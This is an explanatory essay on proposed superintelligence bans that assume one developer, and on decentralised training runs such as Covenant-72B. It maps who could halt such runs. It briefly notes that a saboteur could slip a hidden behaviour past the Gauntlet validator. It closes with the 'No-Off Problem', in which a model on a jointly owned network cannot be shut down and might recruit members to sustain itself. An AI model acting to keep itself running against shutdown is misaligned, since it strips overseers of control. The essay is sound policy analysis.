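# Superhuman AI capability with many owners and no single responsible developer

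## Superintelligence bans and the assumption of one developer

Artificial superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several large companies say they want to build it. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners have wanted the law to stop them, at least temporarily. Most of their proposals assume that one firm trains the model in a building it controls, and that a government can order the firm to stop. But very high capability could also arise from hardware or models that belong to many parties, and then it is much less clear who should receive that order.

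### What the proposed bans ask for

The best-known call for a ban came out on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organised it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The call later passed 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

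In one sentence, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Even if a safety case convinced every expert, the ban would remain in place while the public still refused, and it has no expiry date.

The sentence has no addressee. It leaves open who must refrain from developing superintelligence, which government or body would forbid it, and who would certify that the scientists agree. That is no great fault in an open letter, since a short text can collect signatures from people who would quarrel over the details. It is plain enough whom the organisers had in mind, too: the press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*,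 complains of "tech companies" that pursue dangerous technology without oversight. A later declaration that Ekō circulates, *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), repeats both conditions almost word for word and again leaves the prohibition without a subject. (Researchers have since drafted an international agreement that would bind states and control chips.)

In September 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their plan, provides that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy it. People who break the rule would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. According to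 TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders intends to revive it when a new Congress convenes in January.

A ban that says "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence applies only to those who *develop* it, even though the wording seems to cover everyone. The word "develop" is easy to apply only when one organisation does all the work.

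Industry proposals also assume a single developer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is a property of a single model. A group of agents running on four companies' models has no obvious perplexity of its own, and there is no single developer who could show that the group has adequate safeguards.

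### Models, systems, agents and compute

A *model* is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the instructions for calculating with them. To train a model, a program repeatedly feeds it data, measures how wrong its output is and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The *developer* is the person or organisation that trains the model or starts its training.

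A *system* is a model plus whatever surrounds it in use, such as an interface, memory, filters and access to a search engine. An *agent* is a system that pursues a task through many steps with little supervision. It might read a web page, write and run code, and use the result to decide what to do next.

A trained model's weights are a file. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which it can later cut off. Or it can release the model with *open weights*, meaning it publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. It cannot later withdraw the model, because it has no way to reach the copies that others have downloaded.

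*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations.

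A *compute threshold* is a number of this sort written into a law, with duties or a ban applying above it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill sets it at 10²⁵. Nobody could train or modify a system above that threshold until a new federal department had staffed itself and written safety rules. The department's head would adjust the figure every year. The permanent ban on superintelligence instead applies to systems that can surpass human cognitive abilities across most fields or take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

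Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, but can find out a model's capabilities only by testing it. However, compute is a rough proxy for capability, and it is most naturally counted one model at a time. If someone combines three models trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations each into one system, each model is below the threshold, but their total of 2.4 × 10²⁵ is above it. Whether the law covers the system depends on whether it counts the models' combined compute.

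### Why one developer is the normal assumption

Training a leading model has traditionally taken thousands of GPUs (processors that perform many calculations in parallel) in a single data centre, because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results over special high-speed links. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, which would supply about 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A site like that needs permits and a grid connection, and only a few firms can afford one. The authorities can therefore find the site and identify its owner, and from the owner they can usually identify the developer.

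Safety work makes the same assumption. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), points out that most methods for making AI behave well were built for a single powerful system. An institution that develops such a system can test it, correct it and add safeguards before release. Tomašev and colleagues think researchers have neglected the case where no institution is in that position.

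The assumption of one developer is accurate for now. In late 2026 the strongest AI systems still come from a few well-known companies. When the White House wanted voluntary safety commitments in September, it needed six signatures. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Capability with many owners and no responsible developer is therefore mainly a future problem, and it may remain one for some time. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud and AI companies to keep their lead, since those companies can adopt any technique that improves training on scattered hardware and can also afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the best chips. They made this judgement in 2025 without estimating how large a training run on pooled hardware could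 become, which they left to later work.

### Many sites and many owners

New training methods have made it less necessary to keep all the chips in one building. In data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and then combines its changes with those of the other groups. Low-communication versions let the groups work alone for longer between exchanges. According to Kryś and colleagues, they often cut the traffic by as much as a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

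People often confuse two different arrangements that use these methods. The first, *distributed training*, spreads one run over several sites under one owner's control, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. The sites may be smaller and harder to spot than one giant campus, but a company that can be identified and located controls them all, so one order to that company stops the run.

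*Decentralised training* is a single training run on computers that belong to many independent owners. For example, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, on GPUs on different continents. *Compute contributors* lend or rent out their machines, and the *coordinator* sets the rules, checks the contributions and publishes the result.

Distributed and decentralised training differ in who owns the hardware, regardless of how far apart it is. A run across ten data centres is distributed if one company owns them all and decentralised if ten companies do, even if the mathematics is identical. Several owners could also put their chips in one hall, though Kryś and colleagues, who list this possibility, have no example. They define decentralised training more strictly, requiring that no central entity coordinates the work. Nobody had managed a fully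 decentralised run by that standard when they wrote, but it was a stated goal of Prime Intellect.

Decentralised training is the first way that highly capable AI could come to have many owners. INTELLECT-1 was weak for its size, but its makers mostly wanted to show that decentralised training was possible, and Covenant-72B has since extended the approach to 72 billion parameters. The startups in this field had raised about $145 million by the middle of 2025. Their usual motive is to create collectively owned models as a counterweight to the big companies, not to evade the law. Some also hope to train on private data that its holders would never give to one firm.

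Several parties can also contribute to one system without training anything together. A *composite system* combines models from more than one vendor, and an *orchestrator* splits the task among them and merges their answers. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, an orchestrating agent produces a financial report by having one agent find news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, and then writes the summary. None of the agents could do the whole job alone. (Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis extends this idea to general intelligence.) If each agent runs on a different company's model, every vendor has sold an ordinary product and the customer who connected the products has trained nothing, so it is hard to say which of them "developed" the combined ability.

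The remaining route is an *agent swarm*, many agents working in parallel and exchanging messages, on models with open weights. Suppose five thousand people download the same model and let their copies post requests and results to a shared message board. Each person can switch off only their own machine, and the developer who published the weights cannot switch off any of them. The swarm would not be entirely beyond control, because running models at scale still takes specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres that somebody owns. Kryś and colleagues regard this as a real point of intervention, but one that might disappear if people learned to run models across a true peer-to-peer network, with no central machine.

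### Collective superintelligence and the corporation

The idea that many lesser minds might add up to a greater one predates these techniques. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one form of superintelligence as *collective superintelligence*, a large number of smaller intellects organised so that their joint performance in many very general fields far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. He distinguished it from a single mind that is much faster than ours or much better in quality.

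One objection is that a large corporation would already count as a superintelligence. A drug company designs molecules, runs trials, argues in court and manages factories in twenty countries, which no single person could do. If superintelligence means outperforming humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, the company seems to qualify, and a ban would cover firms that nobody wants to prohibit.

Bostrom's definition does not count today's firms and states as superintelligent, because it compares a system with whatever exists now, including them. The Statement is less clear. It describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans", which could mean each human individually or all humans working together. A corporation easily meets the first standard but can hardly meet the second, since it is made of humans. An AI that outperformed every individual but not the world's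 laboratories combined would also fail the second.

Legislators can avoid the problem more simply by specifying that the ban covers *artificial* intelligence, as Sanders and Casar do. This works as long as the people in a firm do most of the thinking, but less well as agents take over more of it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial, since people and AI together may easily reach superhuman performance. They respond by looking at who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and hire humans only for narrow jobs, the collective still counts, though in a weaker sense. This test sorts the extreme cases well enough, but it does not settle the case of a company whose directors approve nearly every plan the agents propose. A definition wide enough to cover a dangerous combination of agents will tend to cover that company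 too. If the definition is narrowed to exclude the company, the builders of the dangerous combination can easily defend themselves by keeping a few humans nominally in charge.

### Forbidding and paying

Discussions of responsibility for AI often confuse the legal question of whom a rule forbids to act before anything goes wrong (*prohibition*) with that of who pays for the damage afterward (*liability*).

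A prohibition requires an act that the law can describe and a person who could have refrained from it, but it doesn't require a victim. The prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill are part of a prohibition, even though a court would impose them after the act, because they punish disobedience and compensate nobody. Liability requires a victim who suffered a loss, some causal link to a defendant, and a defendant with money. It can apply to conduct that was legal at the time.

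With a single developer, the distinction between who must obey a ban and who is liable for harm matters less, because a victim would sue the same company that the ban binds. With many owners, a ban can bind people whom a victim could not usefully sue. Suppose a decentralised training run has two hundred contributors, including a student with one GPU and a cloud company that rented out a thousand. A law could forbid all two hundred to take part and fine them even if nobody ever released the model. If there were no such law and somebody later used the model to cripple a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to show how each contributor was connected to its loss. It would gain almost nothing by winning against the student, and the cloud company, which could pay, would reply that it had only rented out machines.

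## Training one model on computers with many owners

Ordinary training is practical because the computers share a very fast network and a single owner keeps them running. In a decentralised run, the computers exchange data over the slower public internet, and their various owners can unplug them at any moment or cheat.

The slow connections are the most obvious obstacle. In ordinary data-parallel training, each copy of the model computes a *gradient* after every batch of data. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. The copies average their gradients before any of them takes the next step, so that they all stay identical. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), calculated how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at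 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical upload speed for a home. Each number takes up 32 bits, and the data has to travel up and back down, so one update takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so its training would have lasted about 5,000 years. Even if the owners accepted a ten-minute wait at every update, they could train a model of only about 600 million parameters.

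Unreliable machines would ruin such a run even on a faster network. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the startup Pluralis Research, notes that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even in a data centre with spare machines. When one machine disappears, standard training software stops the whole job and restarts it from the last saved copy. In a public run a participant may leave every few minutes, so the job would hardly advance.

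### Sending less data, less often

The basic low-communication method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. According to Epoch AI, each copy of the model could train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

By the time of the exchange, the copies differ, so each computer subtracts the model it ended with from the model it started with. This difference, the *pseudo-gradient*, has one number per parameter, like a real gradient, but it combines the changes from many training steps. The computers average their pseudo-gradients, apply the average to the shared model, and start the next round from there.

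SparseLoCo, a later method, also makes each message much smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it for the largest decentralised run described below. Suppose R participants, or *peers*, take part in round t. They all start from the shared model θ(t), and peer r trains alone for H steps, which gives it the model θᵣ(t, H). Its pseudo-gradient is

Δᵣ(t) = θ(t) − θᵣ(t, H).

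The peer doesn't send all of this. It sends a compressed message, written here as sᵣ(t):

sᵣ(t) = Q(Top-k(β·eᵣ(t) + Δᵣ(t))).

Top-k keeps the k largest numbers, ignoring their signs, and discards the rest. Q stands for *quantisation*, which rounds each surviving number to one of a few allowed values so that it takes up fewer bits. The term eᵣ(t) is a store of everything the peer left out of its earlier messages, and β is a number slightly below 1 that makes old leftovers fade. After sending the message, the peer updates the store:

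eᵣ(t + 1) = β·eᵣ(t) + Δᵣ(t) − sᵣ(t).

This last step, *error feedback*, makes the crude compression tolerable. Suppose every round of training produces a change of 0.2 to some parameter, but the peer sends only changes above 0.5. Without the store, the parameter would never move. With β = 0.95, the candidate change grows from 0.2 to 0.39 and then to 0.57, so the peer sends it in the third round.

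Every peer then downloads the messages, averages them and updates its copy of the shared model:

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) − α × (1/R) × Σᵣ sᵣ(t).

Here Σᵣ adds up the messages of all R peers, and α sets how far the shared model moves. If α were 1 and the peers compressed nothing, the new shared model would be the average of the peers' models. Since all the peers start from the same θ(t) and apply the same update, they end up with identical copies again.

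For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues set H to 30. They divided most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and kept the 64 largest numbers in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, instead of the 131,072 needed to send all of it at 32 bits per number, which accounts for their compression of more than 146 times. Exchanging every 30 steps rather than every step reduces the data sent by another factor of 30, for a total reduction of about 4,400 times.

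These methods reduce model quality somewhat, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI estimates that going from one DiLoCo copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 copies, a run would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one to produce an equally good model. This is a rough extrapolation far beyond what anyone has tried.

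### Splitting the layers and sharing out practice

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every peer must hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers once the model is large. Pluralis instead splits the model among owners. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes its output, called *activations*, to the next, so different owners can hold different layers.

This makes slow connections a problem again, this time because activations must cross the internet for every piece of training text. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Sending one set of activations at 100 Mbps takes about 5 seconds, and a pass through all the layers takes about 3 minutes. Training requires hundreds of thousands of these passes. Pluralis changed the model's design so that the activations compress about a hundredfold, which reduces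 the 5 seconds to 0.05. Pluralis says it then trained a model of this size on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

Splitting the layers between machines becomes easier as models grow. If the layers become twice as wide, the activations double in size but the calculation quadruples, so each machine spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data. Pluralis also advertises that no contributor holds the complete model, which would let the contributors share in its commercial value instead of giving it away.

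Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is even easier to spread across many computers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The computers that make the attempts only run the model, so they do not need to exchange gradients, and they can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines that made the attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

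The work can be divided even more unevenly. *RL Post-Training on Macs*, by Pluralis, reports that the attempts often take more than 90% of a run's time. Pluralis has moved them to ordinary Macs, while a data-centre GPU does the updates. However, reinforcement learning of this kind starts from a model that somebody has already trained, so INTELLECT-2 shows that many owners can improve a capable model together, but not that they could have built one from scratch.

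### Covenant-72B

The largest well-documented attempt to train a model from scratch is Covenant-72B. According to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, the run started on 12 September 2025 with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues at Covenant AI and the Canadian research institute Mila presented the finished model in March 2026. It has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all web text. The team released its weights under an open licence.

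Anyone could join without approval, whereas INTELLECT-1's organisers chose the participants. But each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs. Cruz, who leads a rival project, puts the rent for eight at about $50 an hour in *Orion-100B*. He complains that the run was "permissionless" only in a technical sense, since almost nobody could afford to take part. He has a point, but far more people can afford $50 an hour than a data centre costing billions.

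In each round the peers trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the GPUs were busy roughly 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, which used a simpler version of DiLoCo, was about 82% with a model one-seventh the size. Lidin and colleagues report the 70-second exchanges for connections of at most 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. Those speeds seem too slow, because with the paper's compression settings a message comes to about 2 gigabytes, and a peer would need more than ten minutes to download twenty such messages at 500 Mbps. The timing would make sense if the limits applied to each GPU rather than to each peer. The peers' connections would then have been several times faster than the stated limits, as one would expect of machines in commercial data centres.

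Open participation also invites fraud. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays its participants in cryptocurrency, and a peer could try to collect the reward by sending random numbers or a copy of someone else's work. Cruz's own project opened a run to the public on the same network in June 2025, and the run collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks.

Covenant AI's defence is a scoring mechanism called Gauntlet. A *validator* measures the model's error on a small batch of data before and after applying a peer's pseudo-gradient. The more the error falls, the better the peer's score. Testing every peer this way in every round would take too much computation, so the validator tests some of them and keeps a running ranking, like a chess rating, to reduce the effect of luck. It also runs quick checks on all the peers, such as whether each one's copy of the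 model is up to date.

To catch copying, the validator assigns each peer particular data to train on. An honest peer's contribution should improve the model more on that data than on data the peer never received. If the reverse is true, the peer gets a negative score. The validator then selects up to 20 contributions for the round, and the system rescales them so that no peer can dominate the average by submitting very large numbers.

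Gauntlet is good at detecting lazy contributors, but it measures only whether a contribution reduces the model's error on sampled text. A saboteur who trained honestly on the assigned data and also added a subtle hidden behaviour could presumably still score well.

#### How many people took part

Reports of the run's size differ. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports about 20 distinct peers in his newsletter *ImportAI 449*, while 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, reports 70 contributors. Both numbers come from the research paper. Twenty was the maximum number of contributions used in a round. On average, 24.4 peers submitted something each round and the validator used 16.9 of the submissions. Because peers came and went, at least 70 different IDs contributed at some point in the run.

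Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can pass from one owner to another. The true number could also be lower, since one owner might have registered several IDs. Either way, the run had dozens of well-equipped participants rather than thousands of volunteers. It lasted about 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each, or roughly three months. Renting the active peers' hardware at Cruz's price would have cost between $2 million and $3 million.

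#### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1 and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres. The scores are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on standard tests of knowledge and common sense, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
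| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B's scores are respectable for a method that many researchers expected to fail. It beats INTELLECT-1 on every test, as expected of a model seven times larger. The gap is widest on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25. Covenant-72B loses on five of the seven tests, mostly by a few points, to LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

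Covenant-72B's win on MMLU deserves less weight, because the choice of data may explain it better than the training method does. The model scored 62.5 until a short final phase of training on better data, including instructions, mathematics and code, raised its score to 67.1. Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled.

Above all, Covenant-72B's baselines are old. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and INTELLECT-1 dates from late 2024. Clark thinks people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. It is far less capable than the systems that make people want to ban superintelligence.

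### How far the run was from a legal threshold

By the rule of thumb for training compute, Covenant-72B took

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 10²⁶ threshold common in AI legislation is about 200 times higher, and the 10²⁵ threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill is about 20 times higher.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, or 600,000-fold in total, while frontier training runs were growing about 5-fold a year. The largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth as much as a leading model such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it did little to narrow the gap.

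If both growth rates held, the gap between decentralised runs and the frontier would shrink by a factor of four each year and, by Epoch AI's estimate, close after about five and a half years, in mid-2031. Decentralised runs would reach legal thresholds much sooner, because those are fixed while the frontier keeps rising. If their compute grew 20 times a year from Covenant-72B's level, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about one year and 10²⁶ in less than two.

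Growth probably cannot continue at this rate. Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to stop it soon, because developers have not yet combined several available compression techniques. Finding enough chips is the harder problem. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the largest data centres each held only about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. But most of the remaining chips belong to people with other uses for them.

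Epoch AI therefore looked at how much hardware earlier networks had attracted. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A training network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is comparable to the compute used to train GPT-4. That would exceed the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill but not a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

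Bitcoin suggests that such networks could grow much larger. Its participants own about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money would buy a gigawatt data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much people will spend on a network that pays them, as Bittensor also does. Bittensor's payments would have to rise enormously to attract anything like $30 billion, and somebody would have to want the resulting models enough to fund them.

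Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough to sustain the present pace of growth for three to six years. It doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade, and even if they did, compression would somewhat reduce the quality of their models. But it expects decentralised models to remain close enough to the frontier to matter, and it warns that they limit what governments can achieve by regulating large data centres alone.

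### Claims of larger runs

If the trend had continued after March 2026, a decentralised run nearly six times the size of Covenant-72B should have appeared by October. Several projects have announced impressive models, but the models described in enough detail to calculate their compute are much smaller.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
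| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of a training run. Orion-100B, which Cruz presents as the largest run over the open internet, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less compute. His team stopped it after about two days to save money. The run was also closed to outside participants. The team rented 48 GPUs in five American data centres, so this was distributed training under one operator. The run succeeded as a test of whether a model of 100 billion parameters can be split across the internet, but it did not produce a useful model and was not meant to.

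0G Labs also claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B appeared, using technology developed with the telecoms company China Mobile. It announced this in a press release aimed at a competitor, and a higher parameter count alone does not show that its training run was larger than Covenant-72B's. The company promised to retrain the model in public and release the weights, which would let outsiders check its claim.

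Pluralis-8B is better documented and closer to the idea of ordinary people training a model together. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 contributor machines, most with consumer GPUs, took part over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional setup with H100s.

Even so, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a column in Fair Observer, described the run as using "thousands" of GPUs. Outside contributors supplied a modest share of the computing capacity, at least at the beginning. On 19 May, a few days into the run, Pluralis's dashboard showed 92% of it coming from the company's own machines. The run for its next model, Pluralis-13B, was a short trial of new software, which Pluralis describes as a systems test in *What is Agora?*

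The most ambitious plan came from the part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B. A new team took it over after the original project's founder left, and renamed it Teutonic. Teutonic committed to training a model with a trillion parameters in the second half of May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). No completed model of that size was publicly known by early October. In BrandingBuzz.Agency's report on the network's late-September conference, *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), the training news was a run with 8 billion parameters that cost $6,500.

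Teutonic also works differently from its predecessor. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* describes a contest in which challengers submit rival models, and the whole reward goes to the model that predicts text best until another beats it. The contest began in April with a model of 0.9 billion parameters. If each challenger trains its own entry, each improvement has an identifiable author, and the contest looks more like a succession of individual developers than a single training run with many owners.

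The most advanced work on training across distant sites comes from Google, which owns its hardware. Its Decoupled DiLoCo method does not require all copies of the model to finish a round together. A central program collects updates from whichever copies are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and continues without any that have failed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 12 billion parameters was trained across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of training in one data centre.

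Google's researchers built the method mainly to cope with broken chips in very large clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. A single conventional run that could shrink to avoid failed chips spent only 40% of its time on useful work, and splitting it into 16 independent parts raised the figure to 86%. The real experiments used thousands of chips. The same technique could help a decentralised run survive when contributors leave, but Google has little reason to invite outside contributors because, as Epoch AI points out, frontier companies can afford data centres more efficient than anything they could assemble from strangers' computers.

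## Who controls a collective training run and who could stop it

Anyone who could supply eight B200s could join the Covenant-72B run, but doing so gave them very little say over it. Other parties wrote the rules, chose which contributions counted, recorded the payments and stored the files. Some of these parties could have stopped the run in an afternoon, while others could only have slowed it or made it less profitable.

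| Role | What it could know | What it could change | What it could halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the training code (Covenant AI and its research partners) | The design, the data and the progress of the run | The data, the training settings and the length of the run | The official run, by ending it |
| Operator of the validator | Every submission and the scores | Which submissions entered the model | One contributor's participation, or every further update |
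| Holders of the blockchain's upgrade keys (Bittensor) | Public records of contributors and payments | The rules of the network | Registration and payment |
| Storage provider (Cloudflare) | Its customers' accounts and traffic, but perhaps not what the files were for | Nothing about the training method | The exchange of files, until contributors moved elsewhere |
| Compute contributor | The code, its assigned data and the whole current model | Its own submissions and its own copy of the model | Only its own machines |
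| Token holders | Public prices and payments | The rewards, by buying or selling tokens | Most of the rewards, if enough of them sold |
| Publisher of the weights (Covenant AI) | The finished model and its test results | The licence and the version released | Publication, but only beforehand |

Covenant AI had the most influence because it could change the training recipe during the run. Lidin and colleagues describe two such changes. Around step 80,000, too few peers were taking part to finish on schedule, so the team held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) steady for 13,500 steps, which made the run about a week longer. Near step 110,000, the model had almost stopped improving, so the team reduced α, which sets how far the shared model moves in each round, from 1 to 0.65. A peer that ignored the new α would have ended up with a different model from the other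 peers and would presumably have failed the validator's check that its copy was up to date. Contributors could leave if they disliked a change, but they could not vote on it.

The validator's operator could have stopped the run more directly. Contributors updated the shared model only with submissions the validator selected, so if it had selected none, the model would not have changed.

Cloudflare also had power over the run, but the contributors could have gotten around it more easily. They shared results through Cloudflare's R2 storage service rather than connecting to one another directly. Each contributor uploaded its results to its own storage space and gave the others the credentials to read them. Cloudflare could have closed those accounts, which would have interrupted the run until the contributors rented storage from another company.

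A single contributor could do almost nothing to stop the run, because the organisers kept slightly more peers active than they needed so that others could replace any that left. However, every contributor held a complete copy of the model throughout, so if a court had forbidden Covenant AI to publish the weights, dozens of other parties could still have published them.

The operators of Bittensor, the blockchain beneath the run, could also halt all its transactions, and did so in July 2024 after a thief began emptying users' wallets. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the theft began at 7:06 in the evening, and the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, noticed at 7:26. By 7:41 it had put the computers that approve transactions behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. A similar halt during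 the Covenant-72B run would not have switched off anyone's GPUs, but it would have stopped the payments that made it worthwhile to leave them on.

Ordering Covenant AI and the validator's operator to stop would therefore probably have ended the official run. But some contributors could still have continued from their last copy of the model, with a new coordinator and funding from someone else.

### Protocol Learning and the No-Off Problem

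Some people who build these networks want to remove such points of control altogether. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long proposed training in which the contributors would jointly own the model and no one could take it away from them. Long works at Pluralis, the startup that splits a model's layers among different owners.

Long doubts that companies will go on giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and he thinks volunteers could never assemble enough hardware to train replacements. By his figures, the chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could in theory perform about 300 times as many operations per second as Folding@home did at its peak. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, used about 70 times as much electricity as those chips would. He concludes that a decentralised run could outgrow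 any company's, but only if it pays its participants.

Under Protocol Learning, contributors receive a share of the model in return for computation. Someone who supplies 1% of the computation receives 1% of the credentials needed to use the model, and can use or sell them. The network stores several copies of each piece of the model across its members' machines, and the members work together to answer each request.

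These credentials would be worth little if anyone could copy the whole model, because a company with an efficient data centre could then run it more cheaply than the network could. Long therefore requires the weights to be *unextractable*, meaning that no person or group can assemble a usable copy without spending more on computation than it would take to train the model from scratch.

The same design creates what he calls the *No-Off Problem*. If a company's model becomes dangerous, a few people can cut the power to its servers. A model on such a network keeps running as long as enough members stay online to hold all its pieces. To stop it, nearly all of them would have to leave at about the same time and give up income. New members would also have to refuse the money, and a more capable model would presumably earn more and attract more of them. If the model could influence people, it might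 recruit new members itself. Long considers the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of his proposal.

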